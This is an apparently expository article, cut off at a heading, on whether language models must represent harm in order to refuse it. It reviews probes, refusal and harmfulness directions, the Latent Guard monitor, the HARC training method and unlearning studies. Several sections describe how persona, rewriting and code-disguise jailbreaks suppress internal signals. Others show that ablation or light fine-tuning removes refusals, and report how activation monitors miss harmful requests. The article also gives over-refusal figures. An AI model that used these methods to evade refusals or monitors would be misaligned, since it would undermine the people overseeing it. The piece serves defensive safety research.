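# Does a Language Model Need to Represent Harm in Order to Recognize and Refuse It?

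## What "representing harm" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developer trains it in two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue almost any text, a racist pamphlet as readily as a cake recipe. In safety training, the developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones.

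Safety training is easy to get around. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to answer what it would normally refuse, and anyone who can download a model's weights can train the refusals away. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute the problem to pretraining, because capabilities a model learns there are extremely hard to remove. Some developers have therefore targeted the harmful material itself by leaving it out of pretraining, erasing it from the finished model, or disabling the parts of the network that produce harmful answers.

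Such removals may take away too much. A model with no knowledge of harm may be unable to predict it. It could help someone stalk a former partner because it doesn't connect the request with stalking. It could also work poorly as a monitor, a system that checks another model's inputs, outputs or activity and flags harm.

### Where the worry comes from

Rathi and Radford raise the worry that a model might need the undesired knowledge in order to respond to it properly, "for example by refusing". They credit the idea to Jeff Wu's blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (May 2021), in which Wu asked how one might train an anti-racist language model. The easy way is to remove racist documents from the training data. But a user can still ask the resulting model for an essay defending an overtly racist thesis, and its response then depends on how it generalizes from the data it did see. Wu preferred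 to keep the racist documents, treat pretraining as the stage for "learning knowledge", and use a later stage to teach the model to argue against the thesis. He compared this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it instead of sheltering them, though he called the analogy very imperfect.

Wu complained that filtering sidesteps the question of what behaviour developers want. He also expected it to work less well over time, because better models would infer the intent behind a racist prompt even without having seen similar intents in pretraining. This is milder than the claim his post is now cited for, that a sheltered model cannot refuse. His prediction is also hard to reconcile with that stronger claim, since a model that can infer the intent of a racist request without having read racist essays already has much of what it needs to recognize the request. Wu's example also concerns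 an attitude, whereas Rathi and Radford have technical capabilities in mind, such as help with bioweapons, and a lesson about one may not apply to the other.

Leahy and Biderman (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values*, argued that if mere exposure to unethical content makes a model dangerous, the model is "broken at its core" and the exposure is not the real fault. *Redwood Research’s current project*, which describes work at an AI safety organization, gives a small example of models missing harm. Given a story snippet in which something bad happens to a character called Fil, smaller models such as GPT-3 Curie continued as if he were fine, while the largest GPT-3 model got it right. One snippet is weak evidence, but the smaller models seem to have failed because they didn't understand the story, not because they lacked any special familiarity with injury.

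### Four abilities, and three things a model may hold

Take a user who asks how to read a former partner's messages without her noticing. A model may be able to do four separate things with this request:

- **Recognize** it: tell it apart from a harmless neighbour, such as a request to recover one's own deleted messages. The difference may show in the model's answer or only in its internal states.
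- **Explain** it: describe what is wrong with covert surveillance and who gets hurt.
- **Refuse** it: decline to give the help.
- **Produce** the harmful answer: name the spyware and give steps that work. Doing so on request is harmful compliance.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, measured all four separately. They scored recognition by accuracy on pairs of harmful and harmless requests, had a language model grade the explanations, and counted refusals by keyword. For harmful answers they used StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives a low score to those that do not refuse but contain nothing usable. *Deep Ignorance*, from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, points out that someone who wants to build a bomb will get little help from a model that lacks the knowledge, however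 willing it is to answer.

The phrase "representing harm" is vague about what enables a model to recognize and refuse harm. It can mean that the model's internal states differ in some way between harmful and harmless requests. It can mean that the model has learned from examples of harmful text, such as slurs, threats, and extremist essays. Or it can mean that the model has hazardous knowledge, the technical facts and procedures that would help someone cause serious harm.

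*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) separates dangerous knowledge, which is access to factual or procedural information, from toxicity, which is a tendency to generate abusive or harmful language, and argues that models represent the two differently internally. A model may have this tendency without knowing any chemistry. A text can also teach that something is dangerous without containing a procedure. For example, a newspaper report of a poisoning makes it clear that poisoning kills people and that the police investigate it, but usually leaves out how the poison was made.

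The worry that a model must represent harm to recognize it has two versions. In the stronger version, a model cannot tell harmful text from harmless text without hazardous knowledge. In the weaker version, it needs only examples of harmful text, so a developer could remove hazardous chemistry without weakening recognition, but removing slurs would weaken it considerably. A crude filter may remove newspaper reports along with synthesis instructions, and Rathi and Radford themselves call pretraining filtering a blunt instrument.

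### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering some truths and then applying them. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and recites them on demand, but still plays badly. More maxims about when to apply the first ones would not help, because he would need to know how to apply those too. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle made the same point about surgeons, who must learn many medical truths but must also acquire many skills through practice.

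Ryle thought that judging a performance takes some ability to perform it, which complicates the hope for a model that can talk about harm without being able to do it. Someone who cannot play chess can see every move on the board but cannot tell a clever one from a stupid one. A competent critic of embroidery, he held, must at least know how to sew. He then added that the critic needs less competence than the performer, so a good drama critic may be an indifferent actor. Know-how comes in degrees, and a little of it may be enough to judge.

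How far this supports the worry depends on what the model has to judge. Ryle's critic judges how well someone does something, and a model plausibly needs some of a chemist's know-how to make a similar judgment, such as whether a proposed synthesis would work. But to refuse a request for nerve gas, the model only has to understand what the request is for, and knowing that nerve gas kills people helps a lot with that.

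Ryle's distinction is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the rival view, defended by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson in 2001, that knowing how to do something is knowing that some particular way is a way to do it. The standard objection concerns a pupil whose swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells him, truly, that he could swim that way too. The pupil then knows the fact but still doesn't know how to swim. Defenders answer that he does not yet grasp the fact in a practical way, but critics find the notion of a practical grasp obscure. The dispute matters less for models than it might seem to, because even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, the fact that a certain way of making a poison works is different from the fact that the poison kills, and a model could represent one without the other.

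Philosophy also cannot settle how a network stores these things. Ryle denied that words for skill and intelligence name hidden inner processes. Orgad and colleagues, who cite him, ask experimentally whether writing malware and explaining why malware is dangerous rely on the same parameters.

### How researchers look inside a model and change it

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can treat each list as a point *h* in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Earlier work suggests that many properties of a text each vary along a single direction in this space, meaning that for some fixed unit vector *v*, the dot product *v · h* tends to be large when the text has the property and small when it does not.

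A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations, often by learning such a direction. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, fitted a linear probe on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If a probe does well on texts it has not seen, the activations separate toxic texts from non-toxic ones, but the model may not use that separation.

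A common score for probes and other classifiers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by intervening on it. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*. In ablation, they remove the direction, so that *h* becomes *h − (v · h)v*, or they set chosen weights to zero, which Orgad and colleagues compare to the study of brain lesions. Changing one property with either method also changes others, because a network seems to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this entanglement as the largest absolute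 value of *v · w*, where *w* runs over the directions of all the other features.

In data filtering, a classifier marks unwanted text and the developer leaves it out of pretraining. The filter can drop whole documents or single tokens. In their token-level version, Rathi and Radford either let the model see the unwanted tokens without learning to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. They filter out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models are too small to show dangerous capabilities.

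Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove something from a finished model. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the activations on unwanted text towards a random vector while trying to leave other activations unchanged. The results tend not to last. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) can rapidly undo unlearning, and that filtering withstands it better. Glarou and Jaggi also combined filtering with pretraining steps that make the model actively worse at medical text. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

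### What selective refusal already proves

Part of the question can be answered without experiments on the network's internals. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and refuses 98 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the refusals come from the model itself, and not from a guard classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. The weights are the same for every request, so whatever makes the model refuse one and answer another must act through its activations. Let *h(x)* be all the activations that request *x* produces, and *r(h)* the probability of refusal that follows from them. If *r(h(x))* and *r(h(y))* differ, then *h(x)* and *h(y)* differ. Someone who can apply any rule to the activations can apply *r*, so the best possible rule distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at least as well as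 the refusals do.

In this example, the model responds correctly to 196 of the 200 requests, refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. If we draw one harmful and one harmless request at random, the model refuses the harmful one and answers the harmless one with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. It treats both alike with probability 0.0392. AUROC counts these ties as half, so the refusals have an AUROC of 0.9604 + 0.0196 = 0.98, and the best reader's AUROC is at least that high.

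Almost any two texts produce different activations, so a difference alone shows little. The argument's force comes from a single rule getting 196 out of 200 cases right. Even so, the argument guarantees only that some such rule exists. The rule may be complicated, and a linear probe on a middle layer may miss it.

A high score on a test of harmful and harmless requests does not show that a model's rule for refusing tracks harm. A model that refuses "How do I kill a person?" but answers "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" is not simply reacting to the word "kill", but it might be reacting to "kill" near a word for a human being. A model with that rule would also refuse programmers who ask how to kill a child process, which is a process that another program has started. Refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones, is called over-refusal. If all 100 harmful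 requests in the test were about weapons and all 100 harmless ones were about gardening, a model could get the same score by sorting them by topic. It could also sort them by how unfamiliar they are. Rathi and Radford suspect that their filtered models learn what to refuse by separating tokens they trained on from tokens they did not.

The derivation doesn't involve hazardous knowledge. A model can refuse 98 requests about killing people without being able to plan a murder. A model that refuses everything doesn't need to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It catches all 100 harmful requests, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it treats both requests in every pair alike. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a model that answers everything may still have activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

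### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test compares two models that are alike except that one lacks the hazardous knowledge, toxic text or other material in question. The tester gives both models matched pairs of requests that share a topic and most of their wording but differ in harmfulness. If the worry is right, the deprived model should confuse them. Probes on its activations should fall towards an AUROC of 0.5, its explanations of what is wrong should get worse, and further refusal training should either fail or succeed only by causing over-refusal. If the deprived model can still tell the requests apart in new phrasings and refuses the right ones, that counts against the worry. If removing toxic text impairs this ability but removing technical knowledge does not, that would support only the weaker version of the worry.

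Several kinds of evidence are inconclusive here. Refusals may drop because the removal damaged the model's tendency to refuse, not its ability to recognize harm, and a drop in harmful compliance may only mean that the model no longer knows enough to help. Good recognition after unlearning is weak evidence against the worry, because the knowledge may still be there. In the work that Glarou and Jaggi describe, fine-tuning quickly undoes unlearning. A model that never acquired the knowledge is a better test, provided it is large enough. A small model that fails may just not be following the story, like the models that missed what had happened to Fil.

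## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals inside the model

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in many open-source chat models. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later experiments mostly count against the idea, which researchers often assumed after this finding, that the direction also represents harmfulness. If it did, removing a model's refusals would also remove its recognition of harm. The experiments also suggest, however, that what the models recognize stays close to the wording of a request.

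### The refusal direction

Researchers usually find such a direction with a difference of means, a method that Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a paper on hardening models against jailbreaks, also use. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and average each set. If *μ₁* is the harmful average and *μ₀* the harmless one, the direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

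*v* = (*μ₁* − *μ₀*) / ‖*μ₁* − *μ₀*‖

Ablating it turns each activation *h* into *h* − (*v · h*)*v*, as before.

Suppose the activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful average of (4, 6) and a harmless average of (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (5, 5) has a dot product with *v* of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with *v* is 0. Steering the harmless average by adding 5*v* gives (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6), which is the harmful average.

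Ablation also moves both averages to the same point, (−0.32, 0.24), because they differed only along *v*. The model may still be able to tell the two sets apart, because individual requests can differ in ways the averages don't show, and the model may hold the distinction at another token position, along a direction that the ablation barely affects.

The formula also can't separate harmfulness from refusal on the standard test sets, because safety-trained models refuse nearly all the plainly harmful requests in them and answer nearly all the harmless ones. The difference of means therefore combines harmfulness, refusal, and any habits of wording that distinguish the two sets. Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

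### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins. A language model processes text from left to right, so it has already processed the entire instruction at the first position, and the fixed tokens add no information about the request.

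They chose these positions because they had seen that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the fixed tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this on 18 models and found that refusals fell mostly because the models no longer had a cue to reply. Their output became incoherent, and they did not comply more often. The drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence about where refusal forms, but the comparison of the two positions does not depend on it.

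Zhao and colleagues sorted requests into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the activations for each of the first two groups, where the model behaved as its developer intended, and checked which average was closer to the activations for requests in the other two groups. At the end of the instruction, these activations were closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness, even though the model had responded to those requests differently. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also tried neighbouring positions, but only the last token of the instruction sorted both of these groups by harmfulness in every model.

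Mishra and colleagues confirmed the separation on 15 models with a cleverer test, which uses the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. For two models A and B, they took only the requests that one refused and the other answered. They then computed the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's refusals, the AUROC with which B's score predicts B's, and

*Π* = AUROC(A) + AUROC(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the request, they cannot match both models' decisions where the models disagree. A score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 predicts B's with 0.3, and *Π* is 0. If each score follows its own model's decision, *Π* is positive. The median *Π* was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For comparison, the probability that the model's reply opens with a typical refusal word, about the most direct measure of the decision available,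 scored 0.45. The signal at the end of the instruction thus contains very little information about the individual model's decision. It could still reflect a tendency to refuse that all 15 models share, which this test cannot detect.

### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two, so ablating the refusal direction leaves about 99.5% of the harmfulness direction's length. The angle depends on the layer, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found the two directions closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers.

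Different directions can still have the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues added either direction to harmless requests, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 all began to refuse them. The researchers therefore needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different words. They embedded each instruction in a question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request normally leads to a negative reply such as "Sorry", but in this inverted task it should lead to an affirmative one.

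| The user wants to | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary use and "Certainly" in the inverted task, where "Certainly" means that the request is harmful and "No" means that it is harmless. A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is can explain both results, but a push towards one class of words cannot, since the words are opposites. The refusal direction produces negative words in both settings, even for the bomb request, as expected if it promotes the vocabulary of refusal regardless of the question.

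A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing. The author who replied agreed that the "refusal rate" in this experiment was the rate of "No" answers, and described the refusal direction's effect as shallow because it directly elicits refusal words. The author expected mixed results if the model were not told to choose between two answers, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about what refusal is inside a model.

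### When the two signals disagree

If the signals are separate, a model can refuse a request that it registers as harmless. Zhao and colleagues report this for over-refused requests in general, and Mishra and colleagues give an example. They changed a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" so that the user wanted to "murder" the words in an essay. Gemma 3 12B refused, although its harm score flagged the request only at the end of the prompt and not at the end of the instruction. Llama 3 8B gave the synonyms, although its score at the end of the instruction wrongly flagged the request as harmful. The two signals are least clearly separate in over-refusal. In 6 of the 15 models, most of which refuse a lot, the end-of-instruction score partly predicted which harmless requests the model would refuse, even among requests that other models refuse equally often.

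Jailbreaks can separate the two signals in the more dangerous direction, where a model complies with a request it still represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues measured both signals on jailbreak prompts and found that the refusal signal was low overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak.

Zhao and colleagues report a similar result from fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuning reversed the model's behaviour but had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness signal. Work with frozen probes examines this finding more closely. Such fine-tuning seems to change how a model responds to harmful requests much more than whether it registers that they are harmful.

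### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor from the harmfulness signal and called it Latent Guard. It needs no separate model. For each layer, it compares the activations at the end of the instruction with the harmful average *μ₁* and the harmless average *μ₀*, and then averages over all layers:

score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *μ₁*) − cos(*h*, *μ₀*)]

It flags the request if the score is zero or higher. As Mishra and colleagues reconstruct the method, the averages come from only 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

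Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard classifier from Meta, on attacks that had got past the model, and found Latent Guard comparable or better overall. The largest gap they highlight is on Qwen2 with persuasion attacks, which give reasons why a harmful request is legitimate. Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly, and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. All the prompts in that category were harmful, so a monitor could raise its score there by flagging more prompts, whether or not they were harmful. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it was not flagging everything, but these results don't show how the two monitors compare at the same rate of false alarms.

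Mishra and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. They used 2,248 requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent vocabulary. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically about one in twenty. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
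|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method, end of prompt | 0.78 | 44% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model, including on persuasion attacks. A classifier based only on which words and word pairs a prompt contains did too, as measured by AUROC. That classifier was trained on 2,000 examples per class, but training Latent Guard on the same number raised its AUROC only to 0.65. Latent Guard had been nearly perfect on requests that resembled its training examples, so its scores on familiar requests are weak evidence of how well it recognizes harm in general.

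The same method works much better at the end of the prompt, but there the reading follows the model's decision about whether to refuse. It picks up cases where the model came close to refusing and refusals that the researchers' keyword rule missed. A second check of 135 harmful requests that the rule had counted as answered found that only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. A monitor of this kind is least useful on harmful requests that the model is entirely willing to answer, which are the ones a developer most needs it to catch.

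The activations may still contain more than surface wording. Mishra and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations at the end of the instruction, using 2,000 examples per class. Across all the reworded prompts, the probes did about as well as a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate, smaller model. On persuasion attacks, however, the probes beat that classifier by 0.11 AUROC, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. Latent Guard's averages seem to miss some of the information in the activations. A failure to detect harm in a model's activations may therefore be due to the method used to read them, rather than the lack of a representation of harm.

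### Attacks that suppress the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues' result on jailbreaks holds only for some attacks. Chua and colleagues measured both signals for three attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B:

- Asking the model to play an unrestricted persona left the harmfulness signal intact and lowered the refusal signal.
- Rewriting the request to change how it reads pushed the harmfulness signal below zero, while the refusal signal rose.
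- Disguising the request as computer code lowered both, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

The rewriting attack is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction governs refusal, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. Refusal may require both the harmfulness and refusal signals, or the direction measured on plain requests may represent something slightly different on rewritten ones.

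Chua and colleagues then examined the model's replies. For the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was producing the harmful answer, too late to stop it. For the code disguise, they returned only weakly. The researchers conclude that a model can recognize harmful content while generating it even if it missed the harm in the request. That seems plausible, because the harmful text is no longer disguised by then. But the researchers plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a recovery easier to find.

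Which attack defeats which signal may also differ between models trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave one-billion-parameter models the same safety training and tested them with 91 attack templates. When two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. When the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, the figure was 67%. Results about which attacks work on two models should therefore not be assumed to hold for language models in general.

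HARC, the training method that gives Chua and colleagues' paper its name, tries to make the two signals move together. Let *p₁* be the cosine between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and *p₂* the cosine between the activations at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training minimizes

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p₁*) + max(0, *m* − *p₂*)

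where *m* is a margin that both cosines should reach. With a margin of 0.5, an attack that leaves *p₁* at 0.6 but lowers *p₂* to −0.1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.6, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless request the loss is max(0, *p₁*) + max(0, *p₂*), which pushes both signals down to zero. The formula contains no term that links one signal to the other. They come to move together because training raises both on the same requests and lowers both on the same requests. Chua and colleagues apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, train the model to give explicit refusals, and add a term that keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

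The next table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Over-refusal is the share of requests a model refuses in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Training | Attack success, average of four attacks | Attack success, code disguise | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
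| | refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none added | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| | refusal training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training lowered average attack success, but the code disguise worked more often and the models refused far more harmless requests. HARC lowered the success of all four attacks and made the models refuse fewer of the XSTest requests. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the coupling, because ordinary training also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models already distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than their refusals showed.

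HARC's weakness against the code disguise supports the same conclusion. It helped least there, and the original model has hardly any harmfulness signal for that disguise. Chua and colleagues write that HARC amplifies an existing recognition signal rather than building one from scratch, so its gains depend on what the model has already learned to treat as harmful. If a removal did destroy recognition, methods like HARC would have no signal to amplify. Someone with access to the weights can also easily undo HARC by training the model on roughly 160 harmful examples.

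### How much the steering evidence proves

If adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, later layers must respond to that direction. But the model may make little use of it in normal operation, especially since steering can push activations further than any real request would. Removing the direction is a better test of normal use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports such a test on 200 jailbreak prompts that a model would normally refuse. Ablating the harm direction at a single layer cut refusals from about 94% to about 60%, and the model's replies remained coherent, so the direction does contribute to refusal. The remaining refusals mean either that refusal has other causes or that other layers hold copies of the same information.

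Steering a model into refusing also doesn't prove that the direction used represents harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of noncompliance, including refusals of hate speech, replies to incomplete questions and replies to requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, to almost the same degree. Because even a direction for incomplete questions can make a model refuse harmful requests, the reply-inversion task matters more than the ordinary steering result. Ablation distinguished the directions better than steering did. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of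 the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

A 2026 forum study argues that the refusal direction reflects grammar, not danger. Its author wrote 80 test sentences in matched sets. One set, for example, included a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and versions of both phrased as statements of fact. Across nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for far more of the variation along the direction than whether its content was harmful or neutral. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

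The direction in that study, however, differs from the one that Arditi and colleagues found. The author derived it from pairs of reply openings such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests. The author also averaged activations over the whole text, while Arditi and colleagues took them after the instruction. A second direction, based on pairs like the bomb and the candle, also mostly tracked grammar. But the author used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the differences between pairs vary the most. It normally begins by subtracting the average difference, which is what a difference of means keeps. The study therefore doesn't refute Arditi and colleagues, or Zhao and colleagues. The author's warning about wording is still sound, since any two sets of requests that differ in phrasing will give a direction that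 partly reflects phrasing. Latent Guard's trouble with reworded requests suggests that this happens in practice.

Steering can also help show when the harmfulness signal forms. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of an open model family, took directions from versions of a model saved at different points in training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining already had modest effects of the expected kind, and directions from any stage after pretraining worked much better. This suggests that a model begins to distinguish harmful from harmless requests before anyone trains it to refuse, and that later training ties the distinction more closely to behaviour. The experiments did not compare models trained with and without harmful text or hazardous knowledge, so they do not show which part of the pretraining text the distinction comes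 from.

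## Models that stop refusing but still register harm

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and it then began its reply with a plan for the robbery (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, November 2026). After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it still refused.

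The Alpaca version may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still have the distinction and refuse less, and its refusal rate doesn't show which. In the earlier example, a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones, so some rule applied to its activations must have an AUROC of at least 0.98. If fine-tuning cuts the harmful refusals to 40 and leaves the harmless ones at 2, the refusals themselves have an AUROC of only 0.69. The best rule applied to the activations must score at least that, but it might still score 0.98 or it might have dropped to 0.69. The developer has to teach the distinction again if the model has lost it, but otherwise only has to get the model to act on it.

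### Frozen probes

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain instructions, while GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) cover narrow tasks. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, producing 120 models. For these they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They made another 18 models by retraining all the weights of two of the original eight on the instruction datasets.

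Of these 138 models, 84 had weakened refusal, which the researchers define as complying with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model did. The instruction datasets caused nearly all of these cases. GSM8K weakened refusal only in OLMo 2 13B.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted linear probes on each model using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They placed the probes at the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt, the two positions where Zhao and colleagues had found the harmfulness and refusal signals. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models. This tested whether the information that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests was still where it had been in the original model. Refitting the probes on each fine-tuned model would have shown only that the information was somewhere in the activations.

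AUROC is a poor measure of partial loss here because it was close to 1 almost everywhere. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the probe's scores on the two kinds of request were:

*d′* = (*m₁* − *m₀*) / *s*

Here *m₁* and *m₀* are the average scores on harmful and harmless requests, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. Retention is *d′* in the fine-tuned model divided by *d′* in the original.

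Suppose harmful requests score 20 on average and harmless ones score 0, both with a standard deviation of 2, so *d′* is 10. Fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 12 and raises both standard deviations to 3, so *d′* falls to 4 and retention is 0.4. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, AUROC is still above 0.99, but a threshold of 10, halfway between the original averages, now misses about a quarter of the harmful requests.

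### What survived, and where

At the end of the instruction, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and retention between 0.97 and 1.13. These included a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. In models whose refusal had weakened, the activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction stayed the same.

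At the end of the prompt, just before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models whose refusal had held. With the original threshold, the probe at this position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the instruction. It never flagged a harmless request. Across all 138 models, retention at the end of the prompt had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance.

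The bank-robbery request shows the same pattern. Scores are scaled so that the original model averages 0 on harmless requests and 1 on harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, the request scored 1.02 in the original model, 0.52 after training on Alpaca and 1.01 after training on GSM8K. At the end of the instruction, it still registered as harmful after training on either dataset.

For other requests, the model tended to answer when the score dropped, but not always. After the Alpaca training, the score for a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed at 0.99, and the model refused. But the score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined, with a warning instead of its stock refusal. The original model's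 scores did little to predict which requests the fine-tuned models would answer, so these models were not simply answering the borderline cases.

The activations also changed earlier than the behaviour did. In 22 training runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the end of the prompt had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, and it finished at 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the change in the activations causes the loss of refusal, but a third change could also cause both and affect behaviour later.

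### Checks on the probe

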